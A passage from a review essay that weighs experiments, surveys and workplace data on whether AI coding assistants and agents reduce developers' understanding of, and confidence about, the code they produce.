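The participants in the Trio experiment took the quiz soon after the tasks and were not retested. The gap might have faded within a month if both groups had forgotten most of what they knew about Trio, or it might have lasted, as it did over 48 hours in Sydney. Developers who kept using Trio would have had many more chances to learn it, with or without an assistant. The quiz also asked about Trio in general, whereas other researchers have tested developers on the code they have just produced.

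GPT-4o is now an old model, but it could already solve both tasks completely, so a stronger model would have given much the same answers. The shift from chat assistants to coding agents matters more, and none of the four trials in the table tested agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to make the loss worse, because some of their participants seemed to learn while working out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) offers limited support for this, as its participants could finish tasks with coding agents without understanding the code.

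The experiment covers only the learning of new skills, not the loss of existing ones, because no participant was already skilled with Trio. It therefore does not support the claim, made by a reader quoted in InfoQ (2026), that developers are "eroding competency" in exchange for speed.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) did not use random assignment but covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of practising with AI were associated with slower skill growth. There was no such link among users who had qualified for one of two elite international contests. AI may slow most people's learning while the best competitors use it differently, or people who were already improving more slowly may have been more likely to turn to AI.

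## Experiments on whether developers understand the code they have just produced

A developer can know a library well without understanding the code an agent has just written with it. Several researchers have tested how well people understand code they produced minutes or hours earlier, which is closer to the situation of a developer whose new feature breaks on the day it is released.

### Looking for faults in written, generated and unseen code

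In their crossover experiment, Oertel and colleagues compared how well 35 students, academic staff and professional developers knew code they had written without AI, produced with a chat assistant or never seen. Each task called for one Java method. One method removed a line break from the end of a text, and the others calculated grades and invoices. Participants could search the web and read forums whether or not they had the assistant. The experimenter ran every solution against hidden tests and sent faulty ones back, so everyone ended up with code that passed.

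The experimenter then planted four faults in each method a participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the task the participant had not programmed. Typical faults were a plus changed to a minus and a number off by one. Participants could consult only the task description, which was beside the code.

| | Written alone | Produced with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
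| Average programming time | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time for the fault hunt | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of found faults that participants put down to memory | 59% | 34% | – |

The times per fault are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. Participants took 28% longer per fault in generated code than in code they had written. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.043), and the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 1% to 62%. The simple averages are further apart, at 37.1 seconds for self-written code and 60.4 for generated code, because a few very slow searches raise them. Unseen code took 2.7 times as long as self-written code, although one sentence in the paper reverses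 this comparison.

In total, participants found 124 of 140 faults in the code they had written and 112 of 140 in the code they had generated. Memory explains much of the gap. Based on the shares in the last row of the table, participants remembered the original line for roughly 74 faults in their own code and 38 in generated code, and worked out the others, about 50 and 74, by reading. The lower number for their own code doesn't necessarily mean they reasoned less well about it, since they had no need to reason about lines they remembered. But participants looked for the faults in the same session as they programmed. After three months, they would remember much less of either method, and the advantage of having written one might shrink.

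Five participants thought the mistakes they had made while programming showed them where to look for faults, which fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation of the Trio results.

People who had used the assistant still did much better than people who had never seen the code, so prompting the assistant, judging its answer and fitting it into their code must have taught them something. How much they learned probably depended on how they used the assistant. In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues found that participants were slower to find faults if more of their final code came from the assistant, or if they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both were slower still. As in the Trio experiment, participants chose how to work, so the slower ones may simply have been less interested or less able.

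The assistant was also weak by the standards of late 2026. It used Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for the researchers to host themselves, with its reasoning mode switched off. In ten trial runs it never solved the grade calculator task on the first attempt, so participants who got that task had to find out what was wrong. A model that solved it immediately would save more time and might leave its users knowing less. Oertel and colleagues also consider that a better model might instead write code closer to what developers expect, and so easier to follow.

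Participants did not use the time they saved to check the code. About as many ran the test suite on generated code (27) as on their own code (25), and fewer changed the main program to try other inputs (8 compared with 13). Ten people admitted that they had looked over the generated code only superficially, including one who stopped when the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

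### How many returns would cancel the saving

The experiment has figures for both the time that AI saved and the time it later cost, so one can work out when the two balance:

number of returns = time saved in programming ÷ extra time per return

The assistant saved 10 minutes and 10 seconds of programming, but looking for a fault in the code later took 30 seconds longer. At that rate, a developer would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the time saved. The real number is probably higher, because a developer who has already read the code once or twice should be nearly as quick as its author. On tasks this small, AI saves time overall by a wide margin.

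This calculation leaves out the faults that people missed. In generated code, they missed about a third of a fault more per hunt (8.5% of four faults). If each of those took half an hour to track down later, they would add about ten minutes per hunt, enough to cancel the whole saving. This is a pessimistic case because few short methods contain four faults, but it shows that the result depends more on how long a missed fault takes to track down than on the 30 seconds.

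The figures for unseen code give another rough bound, because someone who lets a coding agent do everything may know the result no better than a stranger would. If each return to the code took an extra 2 minutes and 5 seconds, the time saved would be gone after about five returns, or slightly more after allowing for the fifth fault in the unseen code.

These numbers may not hold for a large system. Developers may save less time there. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* found much larger productivity gains in laboratory experiments than in open-source projects and other real-world settings. Returning to the code may also take more effort. Participants had a single method that fit on a screen, with its purpose written next to it. In a program with thousands of files, a developer first has to find the right place and then work out what else depends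 on it. A developer who delegated the feature may need a day to learn what they might already have known if they had written it.

The person who returns to the code is also often not the one who produced it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested this case. One set of developers added a feature to a Java system, some of them with AI. New developers were then randomly assigned to extend one of these solutions without AI, and the study found no systematic difference between extending AI users' solutions and extending the others. So code written with AI need not be harder for someone new to it to work on. Delegation removes the author's head start, which matters less in a team where nobody works on the same part twice. It still matters if the newcomer needs the author's advice, as the second team did in Naur's compiler example.

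If an agent finds and repairs the fault, the developer may not have to return to the code, and the extra 30 seconds drop out of the calculation. The calculation then applies only to faults that agents can't fix, which will tend to be harder than a swapped plus and minus.

### A game built by an agent or from snippets

*(Im)Paired Programming* comes closest to directly comparing using a coding agent with adapting code from Stack Overflow. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web page for "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn, and the first to fill a row or column wins. The students had up to 50 minutes and did not know they would have to answer questions about their code.

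The researchers randomly assigned each student an agent or a chatbot, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly and displayed each change for approval. The chatbot could not see the student's code. It answered only general questions about syntax, with snippets of at most five lines, so students had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. The researchers compare this to the way programmers adapt code from Stack Overflow. They preferred a chatbot group to a group without AI because participants often ignore a ban on AI, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots.

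Using the chatbot as a stand-in for Stack Overflow makes the site look better than it was, because visitors could often find a complete answer there and paste it unchanged. The chatbot resembles Stack Overflow only as used by people who adapted what they found, and the research on copying never established how many did. It also lacks the site's comments and competing answers.

Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on twelve questions about their own code (Cohen's d above 0.80). The researchers had another model write these questions for each student's program and checked samples by hand. While answering, students could not see their code, except for any snippet included in the question.

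| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the names of functions and page elements in one's code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Say which of two equivalent snippets is one's own | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of one's code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The largest gap is in recognising one's own code, where agent users scored barely above the 50% that guessing would give. This is a memory test, and people would be unlikely to remember code they had at most skimmed. The answers about purpose are more worrying, because students often could not say what a snippet did for the game even when they were shown it.

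The groups did equally well on questions about the effect of a change. In one question, the page has a status line labelled `status`, and the program looks for that label whenever it updates the line. If somebody renames the label to `game-status` and changes nothing else, the status line will never update. A student who knows some web programming can work this out from the snippet, whoever wrote it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but both groups got a quarter of them wrong. It seems more likely that, as they also suggest, working with an agent leaves people with a fair idea of how the page behaves but a poor idea of the code behind it.

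### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a win for occupying all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. Everyone now had only the limited chatbot. The agent users started from games that worked better, so they should have done clearly better than the others if they had understood their programs equally well.

Agent users scored only about four percentage points higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.712). Balepur and colleagues estimated that starting from a more accurate game raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, while understanding the game less well lowered them by about 20. The remaining difference of about six points in their favour was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared students whose first games had been equally accurate, agent users scored lower, by very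 roughly 14 points on these figures.

This reversal is weaker evidence than the gap on the questions. The researchers assigned the AI systems at random, but the accuracy of a student's first game was not random and depended partly on the system. A chatbot user with a nearly perfect game had built most of it by hand in 50 minutes and was probably a good programmer, whereas an agent user with an equally good game could have had any level of skill. Comparing students with equally good games therefore favours the chatbot group. The researchers partly allowed for this by adjusting for each student's score on an earlier web programming quiz, but its twelve multiple-choice questions do not measure everything that makes someone good at extending a program.

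The quiz scores also showed that, among chatbot users, better-prepared students built better games. Among agent users, preparation made no visible difference to the game because nearly everyone did well, so a teacher or employer would have had trouble judging their skill from the finished games alone. In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood more of their code, even if an agent had written it. In the extension task, skill again helped only the chatbot users, though the relationship was weak.

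Almost all agent users pasted requirements from the task into their prompts at some point, and pasted text made up 79% of the prompts. The nine who sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms, for instance by naming the page element they wanted, scored higher on the questions (74% against 65%). The seven who approved changes file by file also scored somewhat higher, but still below the average chatbot user. These seven had slightly higher quiz scores to begin with, so their careful reviewing may not explain the difference.

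### Explaining one's own choices

*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an issue of the Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter for software managers, summarises a larger experiment. Its 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one programming task with AI and another with AI blocked, then answered technical questions about the code without AI or the internet. The researchers used the share of correct answers to measure "code ownership", by which they meant the ability to justify one's choices. Bergh and Vassar's study in Sydney instead measured the feeling that the code is one's own, which a developer could have without being able to justify the code.

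With AI, the median participant completed 84% of a task, compared with 35% without it. The median share of correct answers to questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. AI's apparent speed advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for people working faster on their second task. The loss of understanding remained after the same adjustment, but it was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why someone had implemented a function in a particular way, and not for questions about where the code did something.

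The newsletter's headline finding is that AI "cut the odds of correctly explaining code nearly in half". This sounds worse than it is, because odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Someone who gets 90% of questions right has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by the study's odds ratio of 0.58 gives 5.2 to 1, or about 84% correct. With the same ratio, someone who starts at 75% would fall to about 64%.

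Understanding fell most on the task where AI helped most, which was writing a set of automatic tests from scratch. With AI, median completeness rose from 42.5% to 100%, while correct answers to questions about the code fell from 100% to 67%. This fits the idea that people learn from the work they do themselves. But participants without AI, who typically finished less than half of the task, had less code to answer questions about and had presumably done the parts they understood, so some of the drop may come from asking AI users about harder material. The same problem could affect the results of Balepur and colleagues, who left out questions on features a student had not attempted, although in their data the accuracy of the game had little to do with comprehension scores.

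### Changing a program that somebody else wrote

Most professional programming means changing an existing program, and the results for this kind of work are less clear. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied 15 graduate students who added features to an unfamiliar sports website with 3,818 lines of code. They had 30 minutes to add one feature without AI, then 30 minutes to add a similar one with GitHub Copilot.

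With Copilot, students completed the first part of the feature in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2 without it. Their average scores on questions about the website's code hardly changed, at 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 on the questions.

All participants worked without Copilot first, so they were already familiar with the code when they started using Copilot. That familiarity may explain some of the improvement in speed and test results. It should also have raised the second comprehension score, but Qiao and colleagues point out that the score didn't rise. Copilot may therefore have modestly reduced comprehension, with familiarity offsetting the loss. With 15 participants, the experiment would reliably have detected only a large loss.

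The eight students with the highest comprehension scores went back to look at code after writing or inserting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The low scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the high scorers. Students can evidently read an assistant's responses without studying how the code fits into the program. But frequent checking may result from understanding as well as contribute to it, since a student has to know the program fairly well to see what needs checking.

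Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a bigger program, an online shop with about 250 files. They asked 21 students to add customer registration, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven students could use ChatGPT, and ten could use the web, including Stack Overflow. Afterwards the students sketched how the system's parts fitted together and answered questions about it. The average comprehension score was 0.59 out of 1 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without. Individual scores varied so widely that the true difference could be anything from about 0.25 lower with ChatGPT to 0.20 higher.

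All 21 participants then had to build a login function without AI or the web. Only three succeeded, one of whom had used ChatGPT for the first task.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that such averages hide differences between kinds of developers. They classified eight students as "AI-steered", meaning that they needed AI to understand the system or plan the change. The eight averaged 0.36 on comprehension, about half the score of the others. Four of the five who had ChatGPT finished the registration task, but none of the eight could build the login function. The reasoning is partly circular, because the researchers used the sketches and test answers to assign students to groups. Three of the eight also didn't have ChatGPT during the experiment, so using it then can't explain their low scores, which may reflect earlier habits or a lack of experience.

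Some of the same researchers ran a smaller study with a similar task, *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues, 2026). They watched ten advanced students with industry experience work on a 35,000-line program. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the web. In each group, the researchers rated one person's comprehension as high, three as medium and one as low.

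The medium group had only six people. All three without ChatGPT failed, while two of the three with it succeeded. ChatGPT may have helped people who understood the system in outline but did not know the programming language well enough to finish. It was less help to the participant who had it write most of the code and described the system to it incorrectly. ChatGPT's answers built on that mistake, and the participant never got the program to work.

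In both studies, ChatGPT had no direct access to the program, so participants using it had to explore the program to find the relevant files and paste in what seemed important. In the smaller study, participants with ChatGPT spent 69% of their time trying to understand the task and the program, about the same as the 67% spent by those without it. A coding agent searches the files itself, so the result might have been different with one.

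### Why some studies found a loss and others did not

| Study | People | AI system | What the test covered | Result with AI, compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Chat assistant | Faults in one's own code | 80% found, compared with 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Coding agent | Content, purpose and behaviour of one's own code | About 67% correct, compared with 84% |
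| Code ownership study | 69 | AI assistants | Details and choices in one's own code | Median of 87.5% correct, compared with 100% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | GitHub Copilot | An existing website | 48% of points, compared with 52%; not significant |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | ChatGPT | An existing online shop | 59% of points, compared with 62%; no clear difference |
| Anderson and colleagues | 10 | ChatGPT | An existing online shop | Same ratings in both groups |

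People got more done with AI in all six studies, although in the two smallest comparisons between groups the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the three larger studies found a loss of understanding, and none found a gain. The simplest explanation is that the smaller studies, with 10 to 21 people each, had too few participants to detect a loss of the size that Oertel and colleagues measured.

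The larger studies also tested participants on code they had produced themselves, while the smaller ones mainly tested them on the surrounding program. People who write a feature by hand will know that feature better than people who generate it, but they may not know much more about the rest of the program. In that case, the smaller studies would have found little difference even with hundreds of participants. Only an experiment that tested both kinds of knowledge in the same people could separate the two explanations.

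The losses were greatest for things that people could not work out from the code itself. Agent users failed to recognise their own snippets, and AI users in the ownership study struggled to give reasons for their choices. When participants could see the code and only had to work out its behaviour, the losses were modest in the fault hunt and absent in the questions about changes to the game. Forgetting a snippet does little harm, since anyone can open the file again, but the reasons for a choice, which are part of what Naur called the theory of a program, are harder to recover.

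Of the three larger studies, the only one that tested an agent found the biggest gap, as learning theory would predict. But the studies do not show that agents do more damage than chat assistants, because the comparison group in the agent experiment had to write nearly everything by hand, and the questions relied heavily on memory. A fair test would give one group an agent and another a chat assistant that can write complete solutions, then ask both to find the same faults.

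All the researchers disallowed AI during the main comprehension test. This is the right way to find out what people know, but in most workplaces a developer who has forgotten what a function does can ask an assistant. The tests also took place within hours of the programming, whereas developers often return to their code after months, when even someone who typed it themselves may need to reread it from the start.

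## Whether developers notice what they have not understood

Developers who know they do not understand a program can reread it, ask a colleague or leave it alone. Those who wrongly believe they understand it have no reason to do any of these. Several researchers have written that AI gives programmers an illusion of competence, but some measured only what people understood, and others only how people felt.

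### How to detect an illusion

A correlation between developers' expectations and their results can show that more confident developers do better, but not whether they are overconfident. Suppose three developers expect to find 60%, 80% and 100% of the faults in a program, and find 40%, 60% and 80%. Each overestimates by 20 percentage points, so all three have an illusion of competence, yet the correlation between their expectations and results is perfect.

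Researchers have usually asked people to rate their understanding from 1 to 5. Overestimation is hard to measure this way because nobody knows what test score a rating of 4 should match. Comparing randomly assigned groups partly solves the problem. If people who use AI understand less than people who don't, but rate themselves just as highly, the ratings of at least one group must be inaccurate.

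### Web search before AI

Fisher, Goddu and Keil used this kind of comparison in *Searching for Explanations* (2015), well before chat assistants were available. Some participants searched the web for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others could not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. In one version, the researchers gave the group without internet access the explanations to read, and the difference remained.

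Fisher and colleagues did not test whether anybody could answer the second set of questions, but a test was hardly needed. Searching for how a zip works does not teach people about the weather, so the two groups should have known about the same amount. The comparison can't show whether the searchers overrated their knowledge or the others underrated theirs. Eliseev and Marsh replicated the effect in 2023, again comparing people who searched for explanations with people who only read them.

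If web search inflates people's view of their own knowledge, it probably did the same to programmers who looked things up on Stack Overflow, though none of the studies of copying checked. Evidence that AI users overestimate their knowledge would therefore not be enough to distinguish using AI from copying from Stack Overflow. A coding agent might even weaken this effect, since it is harder for people to mistake code for their own knowledge if they have never read it.

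### Beginners who finished anyway

*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) did much to spread the phrase "illusion of competence" in research on AI and programming. The researchers watched 21 students from a first programming course write a short C++ program, which had to read numbers until the user entered zero, then report whether more of them were positive or negative. The students could use GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. The researchers tracked where on the screen the students looked, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

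Twenty of the 21 participants finished within the 35 minutes. Ten had struggled, and nine of those reached a working program with the help of AI. Prather and colleagues concluded that most of the ten thought they understood more than they did.

The evidence is mainly that students' words did not match their actions. One student claimed to use ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", then pasted in its code and had to ask the researcher how a loop stops. Another said ChatGPT had helped validate their own approach, when it had supplied the solution.

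These students misdescribed how they had used the tool, which is different from overrating what they knew. One of the students who struggled said, "I really don't understand code at all", and another called themselves a failure for giving up too soon. Students who made more discouraged remarks about their own ability also tended to run into more difficulties (r = 0.55). On a questionnaire a week later, more confident students tended to have better grades (r = 0.55). So students' confidence matched their ability to some extent. Nobody tested the students without AI, so the claim that they overrated their knowledge is an inference from observation, though a plausible one for some of them.

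A comparison with an earlier study is more persuasive. Before AI assistants were common, 31 students tried the same problem under the same time limit. Eleven failed, and all of them realised that they could not solve it. With AI, only one student failed. A student who runs out of time with a broken program learns something about their own ability, and AI removed most of those failures. The comparison is loose because the students were different people in different years, but better models would strengthen this effect. In 2024, Copilot kept suggesting code for the wrong problem. A current agent would probably write this program correctly at once, so students would see even fewer signs that they could not solve the problem themselves.

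If people learn how much they know by failing, they should also learn it when they have to work without AI. *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (Aiersilan, 2026), a proposal for measuring what students learn when they delegate coding, describes a 2025 study in which Rojas-Galeano had 20 undergraduates complete programming tasks with AI and then extend their programs without it. The students reported moderate to high confidence while using AI, but many struggled without it, even when the extension was simpler than the original task. One said that people think they understand how the code works until they try to create it themselves.

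This comes closer to measuring a gap, but the study had no group that worked without AI throughout, and such a group might also have been overconfident, as beginners often are. The students' opinions are ambiguous as well. Their ratings of how well they could work without AI correlated with how hard they found the unaided task (ρ = 0.58), which Aiersilan takes to mean that those who struggled most recognised their dependence. If so, the students with the weakest understanding were among the least mistaken about it, at least by the time they answered. Only three students' answers fitted the theme of AI masking partial understanding.

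### Reading what the code should do

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how a beginner might misjudge generated code. The researchers gave 32 students who had taken one programming course five short AI-generated Python functions each. The students first read a description of what a function should do and predicted the right output for three inputs. They then read the code and predicted what it would return. Half of the functions were faulty, and the researchers had warned the students that the two outputs might differ.

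One function was supposed to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "pot" and "lid", it should return "dil" and "top". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "lid" and "pot". A student who says the faulty version returns "dil" and "top" has probably reported what the function was meant to do instead of tracing its last step.

The students predicted all three outputs correctly for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions. Twenty-nine of the 32 at least once predicted the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work. The others may not have noticed that they were making this assumption, or some may have misread the code and arrived at the expected answer by accident.

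The students were aware of much of what they didn't understand. Eighteen reported that the code contained Python features they didn't know, and 16 said they had seen code that looked wrong but whose output they couldn't work out. Zi and colleagues also asked students to rate their confidence after each set of predictions, but they don't report how these ratings compared with the scores. Students who did worse also felt less successful at the end, but by then they had seen their results. The study therefore shows that beginners understood little of the code, but not that they thought they understood more. It also didn't test students on code written by people, so they might have had as much trouble with a terse answer from Stack Overflow.

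### Judging security and speed

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared how secure participants thought their code was with how secure it actually was. They gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Everyone could use the web, and 33 randomly assigned participants could also use Codex. After each task, participants rated the security of their solution.

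On all five tasks, participants with AI rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did, but on four of the tasks they wrote secure solutions less often. For instance, 36% of them wrote database code that was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary input field, compared with 7% of those without AI. When asked to encrypt a message, 21% of those with AI wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without.

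The result is weaker than the abstract suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in experience, the effect of AI on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). No individual task showed a significant effect after they corrected for running several tests. They also report that people who wrote insecure encryption rated its security at 3.5 on average if they had AI and 2.0 if they didn't, though the 2.0 appears to come from two people.

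Even so, this is the clearest case in programming of people doing worse with AI while feeling more confident in their work. Codex is long obsolete, and a current model would avoid many of these mistakes, so its users' confidence would more often be justified. The misjudgement was also about security, which is only one part of understanding code. Someone can follow every line of a database query and still not know that an attacker could exploit it.

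Developers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. It randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

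The slowdown finding is now out of date. In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the design of its experiment and that it thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. *(Im)Paired Programming* notes that METR's researchers have acknowledged problems such as selection bias. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to do tasks without it, or hold back the tasks where it would help most, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. But this does not explain why the developers in 2025 were wrong by 39 percentage points about how AI had affected the speed of work they had just done. To judge the time saved, developers have to imagine how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they cannot observe.

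Without such a comparison, people may judge by the amount of code they produce. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program as part of their research. Among regular AI users, those who typically accepted more lines of generated code at once felt more productive (r = 0.31). The number of lines accepted explained about 10% of the variation in perceived productivity, more than any other single factor. The relationship was almost as strong when the researchers left out a question about producing more lines of code, which might have created it.

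Less experienced programmers also felt somewhat more productive with AI, as did those who used testing, code review and similar practices less. Experience made little difference among scientists who used these practices a lot. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may be judging their productivity by how much code they generate instead of how well they have checked it. This would be worrying in science, where an undetected error can change a published result. But scientists who accept long blocks of code may in fact get more done, and inexperienced programmers may gain the most from AI. The survey measured neither output nor understanding, so it can't show whether the scientists judged their productivity correctly.

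### People who noticed the difference

When researchers asked people how well they understood code, the answers were often fairly accurate. Oertel and colleagues had participants rate their understanding of each solution before telling them they would have to look for planted faults. The average rating was about 4.7 out of 5 for code they had written themselves and 4.3 for code they had produced with the assistant. Each additional point in the rating was associated with about 20% less time per fault (p = 0.041).

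Of the 33 people whose ratings were available, 12 rated their own code higher, three rated the generated code higher, and 18 rated both the same. Many of the 18 may have been right that they understood both programs about equally well, because the difference in the test was only about one additional missed fault for every three participants. Also, 24 people gave their own code the top rating, so they could not have rated the generated code higher. The equal ratings therefore may not mean that about half of the participants failed to notice a difference.

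In interviews after the fault hunt, all participants agreed that they generally understood generated code less well than their own. By then the experimenter had explained the purpose of the study and gone through the faults they had missed, which may have encouraged this answer. Some people may underestimate what they learn from working with an assistant. Nine said that they usually understood generated code poorly and that it felt more like unfamiliar code, but in the experiment participants found faults in generated code in about half the time they needed for code they had never seen. One participant found the unseen program easier than their own generated one and thought this was because a human had written it, although an AI model had written both.

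Students in *(Im)Paired Programming* who used the agent also reported understanding their code less well than those who used the limited chatbot, and they did score lower. Across both groups, students' ratings of their understanding explained about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores. Their ratings of how easily they could extend the code explained about a fifth of the variation in how well they later did so. Some of this accuracy may come from the difference between the groups. If agent users had rated themselves a little lower only because they knew that agents tend to weaken understanding, their ratings would still have partly matched the scores, even if they had no insight into their own understanding.

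The programmers who learned Trio with a chat assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment likewise reported learning less than those without one, and they scored lower on the quiz. None of these three experiments supports the idea that people who use AI believe they have understood as much as they would have by writing the code. The experiments don't rule out overestimation, because people can know that they understand less and still overestimate how much they understand, like the three developers with the perfect correlation.

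Developers may judge their understanding more accurately than they judge security or speed because they can usually remember whether they read a piece of code, struggled with it or pasted it in. That memory is a reasonable guide to how well they understand the code. They have no comparable sign that a query is open to attack or that they would have finished the task faster by hand. Similarly, beginners reading code can see that a symbol is unfamiliar, but they can't so easily see that they have mistaken a function's purpose for its behaviour.

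### Deceived, or content with the trade

Perhaps many developers know what they haven't understood and have decided that understanding every line isn't worth the time. Eleven participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues said they were more willing to leave code to AI if it was simple, easy to check or not critical. They were also more likely to accept understanding such code less. Seven avoided AI for coding when they were learning something or working on a hobby project, because they wanted to understand the result. These participants seem to choose how much to understand according to what they need.

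Other remarks are consistent with this. One participant in the security experiment was unsure about a detail of a key and said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." A student who used the agent in *(Im)Paired Programming* rarely reviewed its changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Both postponed the work, and the student apparently expected to regret it. They already knew they were leaving code unchecked, so more accurate self-knowledge would not have changed their behaviour much.

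The students in that experiment also seem to have chosen deliberately, since agent users preferred the agent although they knew they had understood less. Even students who had just worked with the chatbot rated the agent higher for future tasks (3.9 out of 5, against 2.7 for the chatbot), and they rated switching between the two slightly higher still. However, the students were choosing between a capable tool and a deliberately limited one. They also received course credit for taking part, and had little reason to care whether they would understand a noughts-and-crosses game a week later.

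More importantly, they stated these preferences when they thought the game was finished. Only 16% had expected to have to extend it. In written comments afterwards, many still praised the agent's speed and accuracy, but one explained that not having fully reviewed the code had made it much harder to understand everything. People can correctly rate how well they understand a program and still be mistaken about their cognitive debt, because they misjudge what they will need to know later.

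Neither reading fits all the evidence. Developers who delegate often notice that they understand less, so "deceived" is too strong for most of the people in the three experiments that tested understanding. The word fits better for security and time saved, and it may fit some beginners, although the best-known study of beginners did not test what they could do without AI. To be "content with the trade", people must know roughly what they are giving up, but most of these researchers asked only how well people felt they understood the code.

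A better experiment would ask developers how many of the planted faults they expected to find, then offer them time to study the code before the search in exchange for a small part of their pay. Developers who wrongly believed they understood the code would predict too high a score and decline the offer. Those who had knowingly accepted code they did not understand would predict a low score but might also decline, so only the predictions would distinguish the two groups.

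## Evidence from workplaces: output records, surveys and interviews

In most of the experiments, people worked for an hour or two on tasks invented by researchers. Companies and code-hosting sites have records of real work over months or years, but these contain much more information about the code than about what its developers know. In surveys and interviews, developers describe their own understanding, but the results depend heavily on who agreed to take part.

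### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests merged, or accepted into the product, per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

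The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. found no sign that developers were inflating the count, for instance by splitting one change into three, as employees may do when they know their manager is counting something. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and pull requests for features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

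It is less certain how much of the increase came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They estimated that AI users produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests by April 2026 as they would have otherwise. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, and they could not tell from the data whether AI caused that too.

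The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. He and colleagues note that this is consistent with METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down on mature projects. Perhaps working on older programs requires more of the knowledge that Naur called a theory, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain the difference.

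By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, but the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change had fallen slightly. Bug fixes did not follow AI-authored changes noticeably more often than new features did. These results are fairly good evidence against the prediction that products soon break when developers accept large amounts of generated code.

However, a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. In Ginac's invented example of duplicate charges, the engineer would more likely have written a fix. Bug-fixing pull requests increased 2.6-fold at the company, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. They also point out that reverts don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

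Neither number measures understanding, nor do the figures on how much code AI writes. A team can merge working code and never revert it without anyone understanding it. The revert rate is some evidence of whether a loss of understanding matters, but only for harm that appears within months.

### From code to software that people use

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives their estimates for autocomplete, agents that work alongside the user, and agents that work unattended.

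| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
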